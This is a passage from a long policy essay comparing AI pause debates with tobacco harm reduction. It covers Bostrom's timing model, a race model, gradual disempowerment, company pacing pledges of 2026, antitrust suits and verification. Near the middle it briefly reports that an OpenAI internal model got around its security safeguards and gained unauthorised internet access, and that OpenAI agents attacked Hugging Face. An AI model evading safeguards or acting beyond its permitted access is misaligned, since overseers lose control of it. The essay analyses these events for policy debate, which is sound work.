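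His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If all goes well, medicine would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, and the average person would live about another 1,400 years. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if the chance of survival multiplied by 1,400 is greater than 40, which means the risk of extinction must be below about 97%. That limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years, and would fall to 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40.

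Most of the paper is about when to launch, because safety work during a delay can lower the risk. In the basic version, the number of years to wait is:

(1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the chance of extinction if somebody launched today, and r is the rate at which safety work shrinks it. Bostrom sets the annual chance of dying at m₀ = 1/40 before a successful launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after it. If the formula gives zero or less, the best time to launch is now. The table shows the formula's results for different starting risks and rates of progress.

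| Risk if launched today | Safety work removes 1% of the risk each year | Removes 10% each year | Removes 50% each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |
| Risk below which waiting no longer pays | 69% | 19% | 3% |

The most alarming results are in the column for slow progress. If a year of safety work removes only 1% of the risk, launching is optimal under the formula even when the chance of extinction is 50%, because people would die during the delay and the risk would barely fall. Bostrom points out that very fast progress also shortens the wait, since the safety work is soon done. Long waits make sense only if the starting risk is high and progress is neither very fast nor very slow.

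Bostrom then makes the model more realistic. Many people care less about years in the distant future, and most would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. Both preferences generally lengthen the wait, though caring less about the distant future can shorten it if life after superintelligence would be much better. He also supposes that safety work speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study. They might make very rapid progress for weeks or months, then fast progress for about another year before the gains slow down. In this version, the best plan is often what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the system quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before using it widely.

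He also adds safety tests that a dangerous system is more likely to fail. The best policy then has no fixed launch date, and developers launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. This resembles a conditional pause, though it depends on the tests working and developers acting on the results.

### Objections to the surgery

One weakness of Bostrom's model is its death rate. The model gives everyone the same constant chance of dying, which has to be 2.5% a year to produce an average of 40 more years of life. Only about 0.7% of people actually die each year, because much of the world's population is young and most deaths are decades away. The model therefore greatly exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay. For a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, its formula gives a wait of eight months. With a death rate between 0.7% and 1%, the wait becomes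 roughly nine to twelve years. That is no longer a rush, but it is still much shorter than the decades that MIRI's researchers would accept.

Averages cause another problem. Suppose a superintelligence killed 97% of people and gave the remaining 3% another 1,400 years each. Average remaining life would rise from 40 years to 42, so the simplest model would count this as an improvement. One critic thought only a small and probably malevolent group would accept such a deal. Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that his later models give less weight to extra years in an already long life. But the adjustment he takes from health economics, applied to the simplest calculation, lowers the limit only from 97% to about 93%.

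The choice of whom to count matters more than any of these numbers. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, complains that Bostrom leaves out future generations and most of what living people want. He thinks that if you asked an average person what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept in exchange for living to 1,000, they would think you were mad rather than name 20% or even 1%. He also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit similarly argued that a count of healthy years leaves out other things people want, such as for their children to be happy, for the world not to end, and to live in a world they understand.

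Bostrom replied that he would not defend this way of counting as correct, and that he was studying one part of a complicated moral question at a time. He also said that governments already spend far more on present citizens than on people centuries away. That is true, but it doesn't show that voters would be indifferent to extinction, and governments do plan nuclear waste storage for periods much longer than any voter's life. In a note to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he originally planned to analyse the best timing for reducing extinction risk as well. He set that analysis aside to keep the paper from growing even longer, and says he might never finish it.

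Earlier work suggests how much difference counting the future would make. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the one-time risk of launching AGI against the other disasters that could destroy humanity while it waits. He was surprised by how easily risks of a few per cent, far below 97%, could be a rational gamble for humanity, and he warned that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to take bigger ones. Others give the future much more weight. According to *The standard case for delaying AI*, an essay critical of that case, the usual argument holds that even a tiny cut in extinction risk is worth far more than reaching a better future slightly sooner. On that view, almost any delay that reduces the risk is justified, and the 170,000 daily deaths hardly affect the answer.

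Bostrom's calculation also leaves out outcomes worse than death. A commenter worried that a few powerful people would align a superintelligence to themselves and keep everyone else in servitude, possibly for a very long time. The chance of this would lower the value of a "successful" launch, and the calculation should probably include it, since a technology that could keep people healthy for centuries could also keep them captive that long.

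Medicine might also lengthen lives without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that a breakthrough in treating ageing could make the best launch date much later, and he models a case in which death rates fall sharply. But he does not estimate how likely that is. He told critics that longevity medicine has progressed slowly, and that less capable AI might speed it up. If so, a government that paused frontier training while funding medical AI would save some of the people his model counts as lost.

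Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy, and he lists many ways a pause could backfire. For example, an early pause that seemed pointless might make people less willing to pause later. His work is a strong argument against treating delay as harmless, and against an indefinite ban for anyone who cares only about people now alive and thinks the risk is modest. It gives much less support to developers who want to launch without pausing, since a pause just before the most dangerous step is usually best in his more realistic models.

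### AI harms that build up

Some AI dangers could cause harm gradually, as smoking does. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes a sudden takeover by a superintelligence from an accumulation of smaller harms. Disinformation, surveillance, cyberattacks and economic disruption could each weaken society a little. Eventually, society might collapse after a shock it would otherwise have survived, such as an attack on its power grid.

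In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe another slow route to catastrophe, in which no AI system has to rebel. They argue that companies serve people partly because they need workers and customers, and governments partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI could do most of this work more cheaply, every employer and ministry would have a reason to use it, and ordinary people would gradually lose their bargaining power. They might keep the right to vote while the government depended on them less. Each step might look reasonable, and many would bring benefits.

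The tobacco calculation fits dangers like these better than it fits a sudden catastrophe. They would develop separately in thousands of workplaces and many countries, so researchers could compare places that adopted AI quickly with places that didn't. Governments could restrict or tax the worst uses, or copy rules that worked in a neighbouring country. Limited measures would reduce the harm somewhat, as indoor smoking bans did. Kulveit and colleagues recommend tracking how much influence people still have over economies and governments, much as health officials track smoking rates.

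But gradual harm is not always easy to correct. Smokers can lose lung tissue for years before they feel short of breath, and it doesn't grow back. Societies might likewise notice their loss of control only after depending on AI for a long time. The AI case is also worse because AI could weaken the voters, workers and elected governments who are supposed to correct the mistake. Smoking killed many people, but it never stopped parliaments from passing laws against it.

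A pause in training would only partly prevent these harms, because companies could keep replacing workers with existing models and governments could keep using them for surveillance. Even with a complete halt to frontier training, preventing them would require rules for how people use existing AI.

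## Would someone else build it anyway?

Halting AI development at one company or in one country would do little good if others carried on and soon caught up. Developers who say they fear superintelligence often give this as their reason for trying to build it. Harm-reduction workers argue similarly that they should offer a smoker a vape because he will probably go on smoking if they don't.

The claim that smokers will smoke anyway is a forecast about their own behaviour, and researchers can check it. The Cochrane review found that few smokers quit with counselling alone or no help. A clinic's announcements barely change that, so the clinic can plan around it. The claim that someone else will build AI anyway is a forecast about rivals, who watch one another and react. The person making it often runs one of the companies, and his competitors have his company in mind when they say that others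 will go ahead.

Several companies joined the race partly because they expected someone else to build advanced AI anyway. OpenAI's founders worried in 2015 that Google would control it. Former OpenAI employees who wanted more attention to safety founded Anthropic, and Musk later started xAI. Each founder may have been right about the others, but together they made the race more crowded. Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, makes a harsher complaint, that Anthropic's building AI "makes it okay for anybody to build AI" (quoted in Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*).

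Nobody can count how many of the companies that train frontier models would never have existed without a careful competitor. Tobacco has a partial counterpart in the never-smokers who take up vaping, but surveys can count them.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how teams that all want to avoid a disaster can still cause one. Their teams compete to build the first powerful AI under these rules:

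- There are n teams. Each has a capability, c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and μ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions hold a team back.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e is its enmity towards its rivals. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

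A high μ means that skill decides the race, while a low μ means that cutting corners can win it.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, and all n teams choose the same safety level s. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Its own win is worth s × e more to it than a rival's, so its expected payoff rises by εse/μ. But it would have won 1/n of the time without the cut, and those wins are now riskier, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if μ/(en) is more than 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team takes half the possible precautions, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%.

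How much safety a team chooses depends on what it knows about the other teams' capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability, x, sets its safety at x/(en − e + 1), so the weakest teams take the most risk. If everyone's capability is public, the best team always wins, and it sets its safety at Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second-best team. If it were any more careful, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety to overtake it. The table shows the resulting chance of disaster.

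| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone's capability is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

The race is safer when teams are less hostile to each other, and usually when there are fewer of them. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest mergers, joint projects and shared technology. They were surprised that information about who is ahead made the race less safe. In every row of the table, the teams are safest when they have no such information.

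The model can't show that a race is inevitable, because it assumes one. No team can drop out or wait, although Armstrong and colleagues note that an agreement could help teams escape the trap. Every team also has the same motives, so a newcomer is just one more competitor. The model therefore doesn't cover a developer that joins to make the race safer and claims to be more careful than the others.

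### Does a careful newcomer help?

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 30% if a careless company builds superintelligence first and 20% if a careful one does. If every company in the race is careless, the risk is 30%. If a careful company then joins and has a one-in-three chance of finishing first, the risk falls to (2/3 × 30%) + (1/3 × 20%), or about 26.7%, a reduction of 3.3 percentage points.

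The newcomer also brings money, researchers and competition, which speed everyone up and leave less time for safety work. If the speed-up adds 2 percentage points to the risk, whoever wins, the total is 28.7%, which is lower than if the company had stayed out. If it adds 5 points, the total is 31.7%, which is higher. Entry lowers total risk only if the speed-up adds less than 3.3 points.

In general, a careful newcomer lowers the overall risk only if the risk it adds by speeding up the race is less than its chance of leading multiplied by how much its care would reduce the risk if it led. If careful and careless developers would fail alike, as Rogero thinks, that reduction is near zero. A better chance of leading isn't necessarily enough either, since a stronger competitor also pushes the others to go faster. Amodei (2026) concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that "being ahead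 also accelerates the field".

Amodei's case for Anthropic rests partly on finishing first, but he also hopes for what he calls a Race to the Top, in which Anthropic adopts good safety practices and its competitors copy them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. If rivals in the earlier example copied enough to cut their own risk from 30% to 27%, the careful company's entry would lower the overall risk by 5.3 percentage points instead of 3.3.

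But if rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices, they might copy its restraint too. Suppose the careful company stayed out and this made it 12 percentage points more likely that everyone would stop. The risk would fall from 30% to 26.4%, slightly lower than if the company entered, even if its entry sped nobody up. A developer could reply that rivals copy what is cheap. A new testing procedure costs a company little and may win it some recruits, whereas a long pause loses it months of sales.

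The calculation is different for a company already at the front, because leaving would not restore the time lost because it entered. It has to consider how much it is speeding up the others now, and whether they would slow down if it did.

### What the developers did in 2026

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay on the risks of AI, Amodei called it untenable to stop AI or even slow it substantially. He wrote that if one company held back, others would build it nearly as fast, and if the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would keep going. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a partly favourable review, Mowshowitz noted how flatly Amodei asserted that others would go ahead regardless. But Amodei also thought there was a decent chance that much stronger action would eventually be needed, once there was better evidence of concrete danger.

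The next month, Anthropic wrote a similar forecast into its rules. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of more capable models, the company had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. With such a lead, it is supposed to delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until the lead runs out. This resembles the public-information case in the race model, where the leading team can be only as cautious as its lead allows.

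By June, Anthropic was proposing that the leading laboratories slow down or pause together. Fudan University in Shanghai published a summary that notes the offer's strict limits. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which is critical of the company, called the offer "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that one of the rivals would always refuse.

Employees then took up the idea in a public letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in which they asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. More than 1,300 people who worked at frontier developers signed it in July, according to IFP, a think tank in Washington. When the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list on 28 July, it had 1,134 signatures, nearly a quarter of them anonymous. This support suggests that many people inside the race did not want it to go on at full speed.

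Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He now argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, and proposed three steps:

1. Each developer gives independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

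Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026) quotes Altman agreeing with Amodei and promising that OpenAI would do the same. Musk wrote that Amodei was "right".

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind: AI had begun to speed up its own development (recursive self-improvement), and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Both reasons concern danger, and neither is evidence that rivals had become more willing to wait. So when he called a substantial slowdown untenable in January, he was also judging whether the danger justified one. Pacing is milder than what he had rejected, so he had not simply reversed himself. He wrote that it "does not mean halting model training".

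OpenAI went further later that month. One of its internal models got around its security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Business Standard reports that the company then paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models and said the pause hurt its competitive position. It did not wait for its rivals to stop first. A company that has lost control of its own model has reasons to stop that are unrelated to the race, such as lawsuits, so this is better evidence that a developer can pause alone than that it would do so merely out of caution.

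On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns its basic abilities. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if the company was not satisfied with its progress on security and alignment. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to safety and related work, and that more than 100 other employees would follow. Smaller research projects continued.

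Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period after training any model that advances the frontier. During that period, it will not use the model in research meant to make later models more capable, though it may use it for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14 days absurdly short. He supposes that, once recursive self-improvement takes off, models reach a dangerous level of capability after six more generations. On that assumption, Anthropic's rule would add at most 84 days, while Amodei's proposed law would add between 12 and 18 months. Only the law would therefore come close to the "extra year or two" that he says could greatly reduce the risk.

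A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence may become. A company would have to show that it had dealt with the risks of one level of capability before moving to the next, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. UA.News reports that OpenAI would rather give up superintelligence than lose human control by building it. Altman and Brockman also asked for common standards, so that companies that take longer over safety do not lose out to those that rush. They did not say what role the government would have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

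These events show that companies had some choice about whether to build it anyway, at least over a few weeks or months. Anthropic put off a training run, OpenAI stopped several, and neither collapsed. Rogero had predicted that investors would leave Anthropic if it slowed down for long. On the day it announced its delay, eleven days after its stock-market debut, its shares rose 15.9%, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. That is weak evidence against him, because six weeks is not long and index funds had to buy the shares that day. Neither company has tested what would happen if it stopped for a year, and Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

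Critics also question how much Anthropic gave up. The Tech Trenches writer notes that the company's own documents are the only source for the original November date. Those documents also show that Anthropic told investors in October, before the share sale, of a delay of "more than a month". He accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But Anthropic released new versions of two models on 9 November, so its customers saw no slowdown. Others suspect that rules written with the leading companies in mind would protect those companies from competition.

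### The evidence that others would go on

Anthropic's history gives some support to the fear that rivals will not wait. Amodei says in a Council on Foreign Relations transcript that the company delayed releasing its first Claude model for about six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. The delay did not prevent a commercial race, which began when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Claude reached the public the following March.

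Google did not visibly slow down in late 2026. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is hostile to Amodei's proposals, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. In September one of its managers, Logan Kilpatrick, had said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. That month Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, supported Amodei's first essay. The releases don't show that Google was training new models faster, and Anthropic released models that autumn too. But Google had not promised a delay, and nothing suggests that Anthropic's delay persuaded it to make one.

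The US government has refused to slow down. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that Trump opposed Amodei's call, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". His administration has encouraged companies to police themselves through the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence and set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

Trump and Amodei agree that the United States should stay ahead of China, but Trump has not done everything he could to keep the lead. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that he has been open to selling China Nvidia's H200 chips and has not so far taken tougher measures against chip smuggling in Southeast Asia. He may be holding back because China can restrict exports of the rare earths that American weapons need. Still, Trump says the lead is too small to allow a slowdown, when he could enlarge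 it in other ways.

China's reaction to the September essay was hostile. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, which accused Amodei of trying to hold back China's AI and shut the country out of global AI governance. The newspaper had some grounds for this, since Amodei had asked democratic governments to seek China's cooperation but also to keep advanced chips from it and maintain as large a lead as possible. China's hostility to that package is weak evidence of how it would respond to an offer that bound both sides equally.

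Chinese companies might also slow down without agreeing to anything. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from them. They train their own models on the outputs of American models, which is called distillation, and adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work. If distillation and similar techniques save them six months, holding back new American models for six extra months would also delay what they can learn from. ChinaTalk concludes that a slowdown by the United States alone would use up part of its lead but probably not all of it.

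Alexander made a similar case a year earlier in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He put the American advantage in computing power at about ten to one, which he thought was worth one to two years. He considered the cost of safety rules too small to matter, but he was estimating the cost of ordinary regulation, not of a complete halt. More recent estimates of the lead are shorter. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead.

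A year's halt would be much riskier. Chinese developers could copy what was already public and catch up with the last American models, but after that they would have to make advances themselves. They would probably be slower, but nobody knows by how much, because they have always had someone to follow. "They will do it anyway" is therefore a stronger objection to a long American pause than to a short one, and it hardly applies to a pause that China joins.

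Mowshowitz presses this last point in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei gives three reasons against a pause: authoritarian states might build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. Only the first depends on rivals. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. If he would not, his disagreement with pause campaigners is mainly about how dangerous AI is, and much less about what China does.

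### What outsiders would have to check

A clinic can measure the carbon monoxide in a smoker's breath to check whether he has quit. No comparable test shows whether an AI company has paused, so each company has to trust competitors that have strong reasons to cheat. To address this, Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, whom he compares with the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. They would check training methods as well as finished models, and would report incidents.

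Anthropic let METR review its internal data and interview its staff, and METR estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. So a developer can open itself to inspection if it wants to. But Mowshowitz complains that developers have not given evaluators all the access they promised, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. Inspectors can't assure a company's rivals that it has stopped work it can keep them from seeing.

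The rules also need precise terms. Anthropic's 14-day rule forbids capabilities research and allows safety research, but much research is both, and Anthropic decides how to classify it. OpenAI proposes to measure a model's intelligence by its perplexity, which shows how well the model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so their figures are hard to compare. Business Standard notes that there is also no common method for deciding when a model may safely help to train its successor.

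If the race model is right, publishing exactly how capable each company's AI models are could make closely matched and hostile competitors more reckless. Evaluators could reduce this risk by confirming that a company had kept its promise without revealing how far ahead it was. But secrecy makes it harder to build trust, as Armstrong and colleagues admit, and the public also has an interest in knowing how capable the models are.

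Companies cannot settle all this among themselves. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law, and Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that companies should set voluntary standards in the meantime, because passing laws takes time. A company that stayed outside such an arrangement would face no penalty and would gain customers while the others waited.

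Checking China would be harder still, since its companies are unlikely to give American evaluators the access of an employee. IFP recommends that the US government use its talks with China to draw up joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify compliance before either country needs them. It also wants national AI institutes to develop the technical means of verification. A limit on very large training runs would be the easiest rule to verify between rivals, because such runs need large data centres full of specialised chips, which are hard to hide. That is one reason Scher and colleagues chose it for their treaty. A rule like Anthropic's would be much harder to enforce, because inspectors would need to know what a company had asked its newest model to do.

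## Which parts of the comparison hold?

Harm reduction's advice to smokers does not carry over to superintelligence, but the two disputes are alike in ways that don't depend on a tested product or individual consent. In both, companies that profit from the product take part in the argument, people who share a fear have quarreled with each other, and a policy can look wise or foolish depending on the alternative it is compared with.

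### Can anyone trust the sellers?

In October 2018 Altria, which sells Marlboro cigarettes in the United States, told the Food and Drug Administration that it would withdraw its pod-based e-cigarettes because such products were attracting teenagers. Two months later it paid $12.8 billion for 35% of JUUL, the pod brand that teenagers liked best. JUUL said it wanted to help adult smokers switch. But a company that profits from both cigarettes and vapes earns money whether or not a smoker switches, and loses him as a customer only if he gives up nicotine.

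In AI, the companies asking for restraint also sell the product. The media scholar Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for pacing. Karpf thinks nobody can rely on the industry to restrain itself, and in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) he adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November and raised a record $81.3 billion. Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that its revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier.

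Moran reports that on the day of the listing Amodei said he wanted to improve the industry whether or not his company was ahead. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* also quotes his promise that the company "will not bend to either business or political pressure". Anthropic delayed a training run eleven days later, but no delay has yet cost its new shareholders much.

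Smaller companies suspect that a slowdown would suit the leaders. In NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, which the United Arab Emirates backs, estimates that his institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. In an industry-wide freeze, he says, "whoever has the strongest model today is going to dominate the market share". Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, says a privately coordinated slowdown would "lock in the advantage of the small number of labs" with the most computing power, money and customers. Perplexity, another AI company, advises scepticism when a company seeks regulation "in a way that protects its market position". (Anthropic helps to fund NPR, which discloses this.)

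These critics also have businesses to protect, and whether they are right depends on who would have to slow down. If only the developers of the most capable models had to pause, Cohere could keep improving its own models and narrow the gap, but if everyone had to stop, the gap would stay the same.

The same question arises over a bill that Anthropic has promoted in Congress. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, says its lobbyists want the rules to apply to models trained with 10^25 operations or more. He complains that this would cover many smaller companies, presumably including start-ups that only adapt someone else's model. OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, an opinion piece that shares his suspicion, puts the leading models at about 10^27 operations, so a limit up to a hundred times higher would still cover them. But PauseAI proposed the same figure as Anthropic's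 lobbyists and MIRI's researchers proposed a lower one, though neither group sells AI. A low limit may protect the leaders, but people who fear that small training runs could soon become dangerous would also choose one.

Amodei answers that Anthropic has supported regulation even when critics accused it of regulatory capture, or shaping the rules to suit itself. He says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. According to UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok also replied to the critics that capture usually happens slowly and in private, while the argument over AI is taking place in public. Yet in September Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He presumably meant this to reassure other developers, but it is close to what Bellamy fears.

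### Sued for slowing down

Four people who pay for AI subscriptions made a related complaint when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly Musk's xAI) on 18 September. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. Their main evidence is that Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's essay on the day he published it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs object to competitors slowing down together, but not to a company slowing down on its own or asking the government for rules.

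Amodei had anticipated the problem, and his essay asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one.

Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio* (2026) reports that the law firm Vinson & Elkins thinks companies can lawfully run joint safety tests or share information about threats. But an agreement to hold back innovation is much harder to defend, because it resembles a pact between rivals to produce less, which is close to the core of what competition law forbids.

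The case is at an early stage, and as of 19 November the court had not decided whether the companies broke the law. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other companies and take its part to private arbitration, but a judge refused to separate it, as Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 16 November in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*. Public posts agreeing with an essay seem weak evidence of a binding deal, especially since Google released four Gemini 4 models over the following two months.

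The plaintiffs also say that only competition brings real accountability. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* gives a counterexample. Boeing was under pressure to catch up with Airbus when it hid the limitations of its 737 Max, and two crashes killed 346 people.

On 12 November four non-profits sued the same companies and Meta for the opposite reason. They want a California court to stop all five from developing or releasing new models, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. Anthropic is therefore being sued both for slowing down and for continuing to develop models.

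### Suspicion of safer products and suspicion of restraint

Health groups usually suspect cigarette companies of selling supposedly safer products to keep people on nicotine, much as critics of AI companies suspect them of proposing restraint to keep competitors behind.

Tobacco companies have occasionally faced that charge too. The Federal Trade Commission sued Altria and JUUL in 2020, claiming that Altria had agreed to stop selling its own e-cigarettes in return for a stake in JUUL. An administrative judge dismissed the case, and Altria gave up the stake in 2023 after it had lost nearly all its value. Philip Morris also supported the 2009 law that gave the FDA power over cigarettes. Rivals called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because limits on advertising make it harder to win customers from the market leader. But health groups had wanted the law for years, and they kept supporting it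 even though Philip Morris might benefit.

Insincere restraint is less dangerous than an insincere claim of safety. Smokers who trusted light cigarettes died because the cigarettes were no safer. If Anthropic delays a model for six weeks only to impress investors, safety researchers still get six more weeks to work. A selfish slowdown might harm competitors and customers, and it might harm the public if a weak voluntary promise replaces a law. Representative Greg Casar, who wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, pressed for legislation within hours of Amodei's latest essay, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

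The history of tobacco is a reason to read the terms of an AI company's offer closely, especially who would enforce them. Karpf makes this point about the embedded evaluators that Amodei compares with bank supervisors. Banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish them, but an evaluator invited in by a company has no such power.

Distrust of AI developers matters most when one says it can build superintelligence safely, because nobody can yet check that claim independently the way Cochrane's reviewers checked whether vapes help smokers quit.

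### How allies became opponents

The share of Americans who smoke fell from 42% in 1964 to less than 12%, partly because campaigners, scientists and lawyers worked together against the cigarette companies. Clifford Douglas, a lawyer, led the campaign to ban smoking on airline flights. Kenneth Warner, an economist at the University of Michigan, edited a Surgeon General's report. Matt Myers, who later led the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, worked with both. Before vapes reached the United States, Myers said that if a product addicted 45 million people and killed none of them, "I would take that deal".

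Filter's *Can the US Tobacco Control Debate Ever Find Common Ground?* describes how the alliance broke up. In 2016 the Truth Initiative, an anti-smoking non-profit, was still inviting supporters of harm reduction to a conference on rethinking nicotine. Teenage vaping rose sharply in 2018 and 2019. Groups that receive money from the billionaire Michael Bloomberg, including Myers's, turned against vapes and kept fighting them after the teenage numbers fell. Warner and Douglas still wanted above all to reduce deaths from smoking, but their former allies now also wanted to protect teenagers from addiction, and some wanted to put the tobacco industry out of business. Vital Strategies, where Gan works, supports harm reduction for people who use illegal drugs while it campaigns against flavoured vapes.

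The magazine Filter sympathises with harm reduction, and the foundation that runs it has taken grants from Philip Morris International. But both sides describe a bitter split. Scott Ballin, a former vice-president of the American Heart Association, said people who had spent their careers in public health were being "branded as traitors" for talking to the tobacco industry.

In 2022 Warner, Douglas and two colleagues proposed a compromise in the journal *Health Affairs*. Shops that admit only adults would sell e-cigarettes, with fewer flavours and less advertising, and governments would tax cigarettes more heavily than vapes to give smokers a reason to switch. The head of a vape manufacturers' group said the limits on shops went too far. The anti-vaping groups mostly ignored the proposal, and none of the four that Filter contacted replied. "There's been much less reaction to the paper than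 we'd hoped," Warner said. He and Douglas also tried for months to meet Bloomberg, who refused.

Douglas tried again in October 2023, when he took over the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, which Philip Morris International had created and entirely financed. He first insisted on a clean break from the company, which made a final payment of $122.5 million. Newsday reports that critics still considered the foundation tainted by the money. One was Deborah Arnott, the head of ASH, although ASH agrees with Douglas about the product and itself advises smokers to switch to vapes.

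### Working for the developers

People worried about AI have a similar quarrel over whether to work at frontier developers. In guidance updated in 2024, the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours said that some of them should. Safety researchers inside a company can study its newest models, with more computing power and better information than outsiders have. They may also influence colleagues and managers. But 80,000 Hours advises against most other jobs there, since their main effect is to speed up AI development. It also rejects the excuse that somebody else would take the job anyway, because the company presumably hired the person it thought would do the work best.

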